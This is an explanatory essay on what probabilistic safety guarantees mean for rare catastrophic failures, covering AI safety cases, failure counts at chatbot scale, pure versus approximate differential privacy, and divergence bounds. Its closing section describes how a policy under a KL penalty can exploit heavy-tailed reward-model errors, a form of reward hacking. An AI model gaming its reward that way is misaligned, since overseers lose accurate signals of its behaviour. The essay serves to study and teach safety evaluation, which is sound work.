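# What probabilistic safety guarantees mean when rare failures are catastrophic

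## Safety claims that allow a small probability of failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have operated under safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. "Acceptably safe" allows for some risk. Few engineers will promise that a complex system can never fail, so developers worried about a failure that could kill thousands of people tend to claim that it is very improbable. These claims are easy to misread, because a chance of failure that sounds negligible for one use can come close to certainty over a year of public use.

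### What a safety case contains

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British nuclear inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), requires a safety case to set out a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same three parts for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

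For an AI assistant that must never help anyone build a mass-casualty weapon, the top claim might be that the assistant will not give such help to people who use it through its public website. Two smaller claims would support this one, that the model refuses these requests and that a separate filter catches the harmful answers when it fails to refuse. The evidence would include records of experts trying to break the refusals and a measured miss rate for the filter. The argument also has to justify applying results from a few weeks of expert testing to use by millions of strangers over the following year.

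People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to an AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

### From reactors to language models

Safety cases spread mostly in response to accidents. After the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, introducing licences and the duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six British industries). In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was to require a safety case for every offshore installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their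 sell by date?*). Railways and defence adopted safety cases in the 1990s.

Aviation, which writers on AI often name as another model, relies only partly on safety cases. Air traffic services use them, but the rules for certifying aircraft do not require them, and flying still has an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical proof that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated.

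British practice requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and has never required them to eliminate it. The standard goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal worker. Operators must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a risk is too large, the operator may not run the system at all, while very small risks require no action. Critics object to the whole approach on ethical grounds because it accepts that some preventable accidents will happen. They could point to British Rail's decision not to fit automatic train protection across the network, after an analysis put the costs far above the benefits.

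The best-known failure of the method is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel met a hot pipe and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) reported his inquiry's finding that the aircraft's original manufacturers had spent four years on a safety case that missed obvious dangers. They had failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and officials signed the work off during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of two York engineers that, because no system is absolutely safe, a safety case should argue that the risks are under control.

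Safety cases moved quickly into AI. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it behaves well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

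This approach fits language models awkwardly, though. A reactor's designers work from a specification and can list the ways its parts may fail, whereas developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues also observe that when a company builds on someone else's model, that model may change without notice after the safety case is finished.

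### Three claims about one assistant

The weapons example is close to real practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devotes a chapter of one of its risk reports to novel chemical and biological weapons, covering the threat, the company's mitigations and its overall assessment of the risk. A developer that reassures the public about this risk could mean any of three things.

A safety claim could mean that an AI assistant cannot help to build a weapon. Read literally, this covers every message anyone could send and every answer the model could produce. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a fragment of text from a weighted list. In the simplest form of sampling, no fragment has a weight of exactly zero, so any text has some chance of appearing, however tiny. Mathematical proof might in principle rule out bad outcomes for a model with restrictions built around it. But *Science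 of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of some seventy researchers, notes that such proofs scale badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Whether an answer helps to build a weapon is one such property. Even the argument from incapacity in *Safety Cases* covers only "any realistic setting", which is a weaker claim than "cannot".

Or the developer could mean that the assistant gives such help with probability at most p per query. This allows for failures but limits how often they happen. The claim isn't useful until someone specifies p, what counts as a query, and which queries p covers.

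The developer could also be making a claim only about the past, that the assistant never gave such help in testing. Suppose testers sent 10,000 requests for help with a weapon and the assistant refused them all. If its true failure rate on such requests were one in a million, testers would get a clean record 99% of the time. If the rate were ten times higher, they would still get one about 90% of the time. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI literature relies too heavily on clean records. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case for their safety.

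If the assistant gave somebody a working design tomorrow, the claim "It cannot happen" would be false, but "It did not happen in testing" would still be true because it covers only the tests. One event would neither prove nor refute the claim about p, and how strongly it counted against that claim would depend on how many queries the assistant had answered by then. In ordinary speech, people express all three claims as "our model does not do this", so a reader may assume the strongest when only the weakest was meant.

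### One in a million, a million times

Let p be one in a million and let n, the number of queries, be one million. Assume that each query fails or succeeds independently of the others. The expected number of failures is n × p, which is 1. The chance that a single query passes without failure is 0.999999, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. (An expected number of 1 is an average over many imagined runs. In any one run there is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.)

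A million queries is very little traffic. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about a million every 35 seconds. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, so the number of messages has presumably grown too.

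Even at the 2025 volume, a failure rate of one in a million per message would mean about 2,500 failures a day. A rate of one in a billion would still mean two or three a day, and one in a trillion would leave a 60% chance of at least one failure over a year.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because most people are not asking for weapons. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations, and a request for a cover letter carries almost no risk of this kind. Nearly all the danger comes from a small number of messages from people who want the forbidden answer, and those people may try again after a refusal. Using a single p for every query ignores the difference between these two groups. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a trick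 that works once will probably work again. Neither point justifies treating a probability of one in a million as zero.

### Catastrophic failure and the average error

A failure is catastrophic if its harm is so large or so irreversible that even one occurrence is unacceptable. An attack that kills thousands of people is catastrophic because of its size. Irreversibility can matter before anyone is hurt. For example, no developer can recall a working weapon design once it has been copied to a few hundred computers.

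Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* agreed that the harm an unsafe action does depends on the setting, so an action that is merely annoying in one setting can be catastrophic in another. They also pointed to scale, since one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous cars that all make the same unsafe choice because of one software fault.

Someone still has to decide how much harm is too much and how low its probability must be. Nobody in Britain has formally done this for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, begins its list of gaps with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. For now, developers who write safety cases largely choose their own definitions and thresholds.

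An average error rate is a good measure for most software faults. If an assistant misspells a word in one answer out of a thousand, it gives 2.5 million flawed answers a day at the volume above, but they do little harm. Each mistake does about as much harm as the next, so the average gives a fair idea of the total. Users correct the errors themselves, and the developer can study the complaints and ship a better version.

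A hypothetical assistant makes a mistake in one of every thousand answers, always in spelling. A second assistant makes a mistake in only one of every ten thousand answers, but one in a million of its mistakes is a usable weapon design. The second assistant's average error rate is ten times lower, but at 2.5 billion answers a day it would give out a weapon design about once every four days.

Weighting each mistake by the harm it does would make the average reflect severity, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the probability of the rarest and worst mistake, which ordinary use reveals least about. Learning from experience does not help much either, because the catastrophe would have to happen first. The chemical industry has the same problem. Sujan and colleagues report that it was still looking for indicators of which sites were vulnerable, since major accidents are too rare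 to serve as a guide.

### A comparison with data privacy

Researchers in data privacy have argued for two decades over whether to accept a similar small chance of failure. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a randomized algorithm's outputs. In the pure form, this limit holds for every output. The approximate form allows a small slack, δ, which people often loosely describe as the probability that the guarantee fails. Its defenders say that a tiny δ allows much more accurate statistics with negligible loss of privacy. Sceptics reply that an algorithm can satisfy the approximate definition and still, on rare occasions, publish someone's entire record. The dispute is useful for thinking about AI because both sides have had to state exactly what they are promising and work out what happens to the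 promise over repeated use. The analogy is limited, since a weapon can do far more harm than a leaked medical record, and a theorem about databases does not automatically hold for a chatbot.

The privacy debate suggests several questions for a developer who says that a catastrophe has probability at most p. Does the bound still allow the worst outcome, and does it limit the system's risk relative to that of a safer system or only add a fixed allowance? Is the probability taken over the users' messages, the model's random draws, or something else? How fast does it grow across billions of queries, and how does that change if every copy of the model has the same flaw? Nobody can run a trillion tests, so what evidence could support a figure of one in a trillion, and how likely is it that the reasoning behind the figure is mistaken? If the figure is right, is it low enough, and who should decide?

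## Pure and approximate privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have cancer. Anyone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last by subtraction. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the total, so that an outsider cannot tell whether the last patient or the noise changed the total. This protection can lapse under the approximate guarantee but not under the pure one.

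### The two definitions

Call the algorithm M. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record (researchers call them neighbours), and let S be any set of possible outputs. M satisfies the pure guarantee if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, changing one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8, so a small ε means strong privacy. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the change can divide an outcome's probability by at most e^ε. Because any multiple of zero is zero, an outcome that is impossible with one dataset is also impossible with the neighbouring one, and no output can prove anything about one person's record.

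*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), a guide to the privacy protections of the 2020 US census, illustrates this with an algorithm that answers whether someone called Jessie has cancer. The algorithm gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise, a technique known as randomized response. With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, the answer is right three times in four. A "yes" is then three times as likely if Jessie has cancer as if Jessie does not. An attacker who started at even odds could move no further than three to one, even if they knew everything about everyone else in the dataset.

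The approximate guarantee adds one term:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under approximate differential privacy, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε and then raise it by at most δ. If δ is one in a million, this increase makes no practical difference to an outcome that already has a probability of 30%. It matters a great deal for an outcome that would otherwise be impossible, because that outcome may now happen with probability up to δ. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* that the definition can leave events rarer than δ with no protection.

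### Two bad algorithms that pass

Damien Desfontaines's *Almost differential privacy* describes an algorithm that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database otherwise. This algorithm satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0, the strictest value. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, so the definition requires only that changing one record never shifts an outcome's probability by more than δ. The algorithm meets this requirement because it uses the data only with probability δ.

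*What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) describes another bad algorithm, which publishes a random fraction δ of the records unaltered. Each person's record appears with probability δ, so changing it affects the output with at most that probability. This algorithm also satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

With a million records and δ at one in a thousand, the sampling algorithm publishes a thousand people's records every time it runs. The 42 algorithm publishes no records in 999 runs out of a thousand and all million in the other. Both expose a thousand records per run on average, and each person's risk is one in a thousand under either. The definition limits only the risk to each individual, so it doesn't distinguish a steady leak from a rare total one, and it allows an algorithm that is certain to expose somebody.

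### Privacy loss

What separates a harmless output from a disastrous one is its privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier the output is with one dataset than with its neighbour. For an output y,

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] )

L is a random variable because y comes from running a randomized algorithm on D. If L is 0, the output gives no clue which dataset produced it, and if L is infinite, the output could only have come from D. Under a pure guarantee, L never exceeds ε. In randomized response, L is ε when the answer is true and −ε when the answer is false, which misleads the attacker. In the 42 algorithm, L is 0 with probability 1 − δ and infinite with probability δ.

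The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace or a Gaussian distribution. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, and its tails fall by the same factor with each step outward. The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, whose tails fall faster and faster. Desfontaines, in *The privacy loss random variable*, compares them on a count of blue-eyed people, where the attacker knows that the true total is either 1,000 or 1,001. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3, no published figure is more than three times as likely under one total as under the other. This is a pure guarantee with ε = ln 3. With Gaussian noise of variance 3, the ratio keeps growing as the published figure moves away from both totals, so no single ε covers every output. The ratio is always finite, though, and exceeds three only about 5% of the time.

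### Why δ is not exactly the probability of failure

δ can therefore describe two very different situations. In the 42 algorithm, it is the probability of total exposure. With Gaussian noise, no one's record is ever released in full, and δ allows for privacy losses that exceed the limit, mostly by a small amount.

Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, use the loose description of δ as the probability of failure themselves, and admit in a footnote that it is imprecise. The description works in one direction only. If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the approximate guarantee holds. But the guarantee can also hold when the loss exceeds ε much more often than that, because the smallest valid δ weights each output by how far it goes over:

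δ = the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) over the outputs of M(D), for the worst pair of neighbours

In calculating δ, an infinite loss gets a weight of 1 and a loss just above ε gets a weight close to 0. In the blue-eyes example with Gaussian noise, the loss exceeds ln 3 about 5.4% of the time, but Desfontaines calculates that δ is only about 1.1%.

The gap can be far wider. *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) includes a proof that any algorithm with a pure guarantee of ε + δ also satisfies the approximate guarantee with ε and δ. Randomized response with a pure guarantee of 1.01 therefore satisfies the approximate guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, even though its loss is 1.01, which is over the limit, 73% of the time. Someone who took δ for the probability of failure would expect the limit to hold 99% of the time. The mistake is harmless here because a loss of 1.01 is hardly different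 from a loss of 1.

δ does limit the chance that an attacker becomes certain. Kifer and colleagues point out that the probability of an infinite loss can never exceed δ. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on an attacker's two error rates, false alarms and missed detections. An attacker who never raises a false alarm can therefore detect a person's record with probability at most δ, which is zero under a pure guarantee.

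The probability that the loss exceeds a limit is a poor definition of δ, though it would seem simpler, because it can rise when information is deleted, and deleting information cannot help an attacker. Kifer and colleagues show this with an algorithm that gives two independent randomized answers about Jessie, each with ε = ln 3. The loss exceeds half of ε only when both answers are true, which happens 56% of the time. If someone deletes the second answer, the loss exceeds the same limit 75% of the time.

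### What δ buys

Allowing a nonzero δ has no benefit for a single count. In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, Desfontaines compares Laplace noise at ε = 1 with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The standard deviation is about 1.4 for Laplace and 3.7 for Gaussian, so the Gaussian count is less accurate, and its nonzero δ also makes its guarantee weaker.

Gaussian noise gives more accurate results than Laplace noise when one person can affect many statistics. Suppose the hospital publishes 50 counts, one for each kind of specialist, and a single patient may have seen all 50. Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the changes that one patient can cause, which is 50. Gaussian noise must scale only with the straight-line distance between the lists of counts with and without that patient, which is √50, or about 7. The standard deviation of the noise on each count is then about 71 for Laplace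 and 26 for Gaussian. At these values of ε and δ, Gaussian noise is more accurate once a person can affect eight or more counts.

Steinke and Ullman worked out how large this advantage can get. They considered a dataset that records d yes-or-no attributes for each person and an algorithm that publishes the share of people who have each attribute. For a given accuracy and ε, a pure algorithm needs on the order of d records, while an approximate one needs on the order of √(d·log(1/δ)). Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 attributes and a δ of one in a million, the pure algorithm needs 10,000 records and the approximate one needs about 370.

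Making δ much smaller requires relatively few additional records. At one in a trillion, the number needed rises from 370 to about 530. The advantage disappears only when δ is around e^(−d), which for 10,000 attributes has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point.

Steinke and Ullman's main result is that no approximate algorithm can do substantially better. Their proof starts from an existing attack, based on codes for watermarking digital content, that can identify a contributor when the published answers are accurate and the dataset is too small. They feed the algorithm a small dataset with every record repeated k times. Changing one original record changes k rows, which weakens the guarantee to roughly kε and e^(kε)·δ. A smaller δ allows more copies before the guarantee becomes meaningless. A very small δ therefore protects even the small dataset from the attack, which is possible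 only if the full dataset, including the copies, is large.

δ also permits methods that test the data first. In propose-test-release, which Lin and colleagues describe, the analyst proposes a limit on how much one person could change the answer for this particular dataset. The algorithm then runs a noisy test of whether the dataset is far from any that would break the limit. If it passes, the algorithm releases the answer with only as much noise as the proposed limit requires. The noise in the test will occasionally let through a dataset that should have failed, and δ has to cover that event.

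Desfontaines gives a simpler example, a survey where people can type in any favourite colour. If one person writes "ultramarine", an ultramarine column in the results table reveals that this person took part, even if the count is noisy. The publisher can add noise to the counts and then drop every colour whose noisy count falls below a threshold. In this method, δ is the probability that a colour with one vote still gets into the table. With a threshold of 5 and Laplace noise at ε = ln 3, δ is about 0.6%. Raising the threshold to 15 cuts it to about one in ten million, but also drops more rare colours.

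### The dispute over the definition

Critics point to disasters like the 42 algorithm, but they also argue that δ is often unnecessary. Lin and colleagues find that when the task is to publish a histogram, Laplace noise has the smaller variance unless δ is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. They think pure algorithms often perform badly because good ones are hard to design. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pure algorithms in Steinke and Ullman's comparison need more records than approximate ones, however well they are designed.

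Defenders reply that the algorithms people use do not fail like this. Canonne grants that the definition allows a catastrophic failure but argues that it cannot really happen with the standard techniques. Kifer and colleagues agree that most approximate algorithms in use can never have an infinite privacy loss. Gaussian noise, for example, satisfies the definition for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so the same noise that gives a δ of 10⁻⁵ at one ε also gives a δ of 10⁻¹⁵ at a somewhat larger ε.

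Desfontaines defends even the algorithms that can fail. He puts the lifetime chance of being struck by lightning at about 10⁻⁴ and the yearly chance that a cosmic ray flips a given bit of computer memory at about 10⁻⁶, and people ignore both risks. A pure guarantee also doesn't protect against burglars or faulty software, so a δ well below those risks adds little to the total risk.

The claim about standard techniques is mostly right, but it has exceptions. Thresholding, a practical method, can produce a revealing output. *Differentially Private Algorithms that Never Fail* (Lyu and Steinke, 2025) describes another way real failures can occur. An analyst runs a private algorithm, checks the answer, and publishes a non-private answer whenever the private one is too inaccurate. If that happens with probability β, the combined algorithm satisfies the definition with δ + β in place of δ. This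 turns accuracy failures into privacy failures, which Lyu and Steinke say is often a bad trade.

A reader cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether they describe this algorithm or ordinary Gaussian noise, so the defence depends on knowing how the algorithm works. A safety case that offers only a bound p on the probability of catastrophic answers leaves the same gap, which would be harder to fill. This is because anyone who adds Gaussian noise knows its formula and can calculate the privacy loss for every output, however rare, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for how much harm a language model's rarest answers would do.

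### Guarantees that limit the whole tail

Rényi differential privacy builds the missing information into the guarantee. It has two parameters, an order α greater than 1 and a limit τ, and it requires that for every pair of neighbours

average of e^((α − 1)L) ≤ e^((α − 1)τ)

The exponential weights large losses very heavily. The 42 algorithm fails this test for every choice of α and τ, because an infinite loss with any positive probability makes the average infinite. Large finite losses are allowed only if they are rare enough. With α = 11 and τ = 1, an output that appears once in a million runs can have a loss of at most 2.4, and one that appears once in a trillion runs can have a loss of at most 3.8.

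Zero-concentrated differential privacy is stricter because it requires the Rényi condition to hold at every order α, with τ = ρα for a single number ρ. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a count satisfies it with ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Anyone who needs an ordinary (ε, δ) pair can get one from a Rényi guarantee in two steps. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some multiple of its average is at most one divided by that multiple. Applied to e^((α − 1)L), this means that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^((α − 1)(τ − ε)). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives

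ε = τ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The conversion gives a valid upper bound on ε, but the bound is somewhat too high. For the Gaussian count above, with a standard deviation of 3.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best α is about 19 and the formula gives ε ≈ 1.3, while the true value is 1.

These definitions resolve the objection that the guarantee permits disaster, but they have drawbacks. Kifer and colleagues, who had to explain the census protections to policymakers, concede that the parameters are not easy to interpret. The colour survey also cannot satisfy either definition, because a revealing column sometimes passes its threshold. Its publisher has to give up the method or accept a δ that reflects a real chance of such a disclosure.

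### How small δ should be

The usual rule is to keep δ well below 1/n, where n here is the number of people in the dataset, not the number of queries. In the worst case, each person has a probability δ of being exposed, so the expected number of people exposed is nδ. At δ = 1/n, an algorithm could publish one randomly chosen person's record on every run and still satisfy the guarantee. Steinke and Ullman regard a δ of about 1/n as essentially the weakest meaningful guarantee.

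The choice of δ varies in practice. Lyu and Steinke give 10⁻⁶ as an example of a δ small enough to be compelling. In Desfontaines's list of real deployments, the next-word prediction models for Google's Gboard keyboard have a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, which would keep nδ at 0.1 even with a billion users. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, uses a pure guarantee with ε = 2. Machine-learning research sometimes sets δ much closer to 1/n. One well-known image classifier was trained on 50,000 pictures with δ = 10⁻⁵, which is half of 1/n rather than "well below" it.

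In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its final advice on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the data. In the December 2023 draft, NIST treated the privacy parameters and the unit of privacy together as the most direct measure of a guarantee's strength. The unit is whatever counts as one record, such as everything a person ever contributes or only what they contribute in a day. According to the draft, two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their values of δ or their units differ.

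The unit can matter more than the parameters. The Environmental Insights Explorer's ε of 2 covers one week of a user's data. Another release on Desfontaines's list has a similar ε of 2.64, but it covers only one day of a user's data. Adding up seven days gives a weekly limit of about 18.5. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) notes that ε gets much of the attention although other choices also shape the guarantee, and that the public learns of these choices mainly from companies' own papers, blog posts and talks. In September 2025, NIST proposed hosting a public registry of deployments.

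Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that researchers should stop reporting a single (ε, δ) pair as the standard, even when both numbers are correct. They examined the classifier with 50,000 training pictures, whose guarantee is ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its training method limits the influence of each picture and adds Gaussian noise at every step. Suppose an attacker tries to tell which pictures were in the training data and accepts a false alarm rate of 10%. A full analysis of the training method shows that the attacker can detect at most 61% of the training pictures, whereas someone who knew only the pair would have to allow for 99.95%.

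Comparing two algorithms by one (ε, δ) pair each can also rank them in the wrong order. Gomez and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Kifer and colleagues similarly argue that one pair shows only a small part of an algorithm's privacy properties.

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a number μ instead. It means that detecting one person's record is at least as hard as guessing whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For the classifier, μ is 1.57. The method can't describe an algorithm that can fail catastrophically, because no finite μ exists for it. A publisher who can truthfully state a finite μ has therefore ruled out total exposure, which no δ above zero does by itself. For algorithms without a good μ, Gomez and colleagues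 recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the whole curve of pairs of ε and δ.

### Turning approximate guarantees into pure ones

Another response to the dispute is to remove δ after the algorithm has run. For example, an algorithm might answer "no" for every dataset, except that when Jessie has cancer it answers "yes" with probability one in a million. A "yes" would then prove that Jessie has cancer. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) proves that an old remedy, randomly flipping the final answer with probability δ/(e^ε − 1 + 2δ), removes δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this flips about one answer in 1.7 million. A "yes" can now occur whatever Jessie's diagnosis, and it is exactly e times as likely if Jessie has cancer. The algorithm therefore satisfies the pure guarantee with ε = 1, and almost none of its answers have changed.

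The same idea works for any finite set of k possible outputs. With a small probability η, the algorithm discards its output and picks one of the k at random. *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* gives the resulting pure guarantee as ln(e^ε + kδ/η). With a hundred possible outputs and a tiny δ, the kδ/η term is negligible. But k doubles with every bit added to the output, so δ has to be extremely small for this method to help with long outputs.

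Lin and colleagues extended this to outputs that consist of d numbers, such as the parameters of a trained model, and called the method purification. With a small probability, their algorithm replaces the output with a random point from the permitted range, so that every region is possible under every dataset. It then adds Laplace noise to each number, with scale proportional to δ^(1/d). The result satisfies a pure guarantee with a somewhat larger ε. The method even works on propose-test-release, which alone gives only an approximate guarantee.

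The difficulty is again the size of the output. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor δ^(1/d) is 0.001 when d is 2 but 0.99 when d is 1,000, and noise on that scale would obscure the answer. To keep the noise small, log(1/δ) has to grow roughly in proportion to d. Steinke and Ullman's √(d·log(1/δ)) then becomes a data requirement of order d, the same as for pure algorithms designed without purification. Purification makes good pure algorithms easier to design, but it does not reduce the amount of data they need.

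It also relies on the way harm occurs in privacy in particular. A leaked record harms someone by revealing a fact about them, and it reveals much less if chance could easily have produced the same output. A weapon design is just as dangerous if it appears by chance, so mixing random outputs into an assistant's answers would not protect anyone.

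## Bounds that multiply a small risk and bounds that add to it

Just as differential privacy compares two neighbouring datasets, several AI safety methods compare a new system with a trusted one, such as the same model before its last stage of training. They limit how far the new system may depart from the trusted one. A multiplicative limit lets a one-in-a-trillion risk grow only by a fixed factor, while an additive limit, or a limit on the average departure, can let the same risk grow a billionfold.

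*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines a guarantee that limits how likely a model is to reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data. The model is compared with a safe version trained without that work, and is called k-near access-free if its answers stay within k bits of the safe version's on every prompt. If that limit holds for every possible answer, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe version to copy the work. With k = 10 the factor is 1,024, so a copy that the safe version would produce by accident once in a trillion answers could appear about once in a billion.

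If k limits only the average departure, the bound requires the extra assumption that the departure is rarely far from its average, and it adds a term δ for the cases where it is. Vyas and colleagues compare the two bounds to pure and approximate differential privacy.

### Three measures of distance

Suppose a trusted policy takes a catastrophic action with probability 10⁻¹² and a new policy takes it with probability 10⁻³. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability.) Call the new policy P and the trusted one Q. The usual measures of the distance between them all start from the privacy loss, with policies in place of datasets:

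L(a) = ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of L over the actions that P takes. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, weights large values of L exponentially, as Rényi privacy does. The maximum divergence is the largest value L can take.

KL = average of L(a)

D_α = ln( average of e^((α − 1)L(a)) ) / (α − 1)

D_max = maximum of L(a)

In the example, we can group all the other actions into one. L is then ln(10⁹), or 20.7, for the catastrophic action and about −0.001 for the rest. The KL divergence is 0.001 × 20.7 − 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is small because the average gives the catastrophe's L a weight of only one in a thousand, even though the catastrophe has become a billion times more likely. For the Rényi divergence of order 2, the average of e^L is 0.001 × 10⁹ plus about 1, or roughly a million,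 and its logarithm is 13.8. The maximum divergence is 20.7.

A developer usually sets a limit first and then trains the new policy within it. The last column below gives the highest probability the catastrophic action could have when that row's measure is limited to 0.02. The first row is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event.

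| Measure | Distance in the example | Highest risk under a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 10⁻³ |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 13.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 20.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Maximum divergence | 20.7 | 1.02 × 10⁻¹² |

The same numerical limit can be more restrictive under one measure than under another. A maximum divergence of 0.02 leaves the new policy almost no room to improve on the old one, so a realistic limit would be much looser. But even a limit of 5 nats would keep the risk below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

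Total variation gives a purely additive bound, the same as an approximate privacy guarantee with ε = 0. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that a limit on total variation is a poor restraint on a system that maximizes reward. The only actions that become likelier under such a limit are those that maximize the reward, even if the trusted policy is perfectly safe. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any action with zero probability under the trusted policy still has zero probability under the new one.

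For actions that are very improbable but not impossible, a KL bound behaves almost like an additive one. Raising an action's probability from q to a much larger a requires a KL divergence of about a × ln(a/q), which depends only logarithmically on the trusted policy's risk q. If the trusted policy were a million times safer, with a risk of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻¹², the new policy could still reach a risk of 10⁻³ with a divergence of about 0.03 nats.

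### KL penalties and heavy-tailed rewards

This matters because developers commonly use KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to earn high predicted reward. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model, which is the language model before this stage. They hope that a model close to the base will keep giving answers that the reward model scores accurately.

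*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy then exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof constructs the policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. These rewards add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Q(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

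Suppose that under the base model a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Rewards above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 10⁻³, as in the worked example, adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

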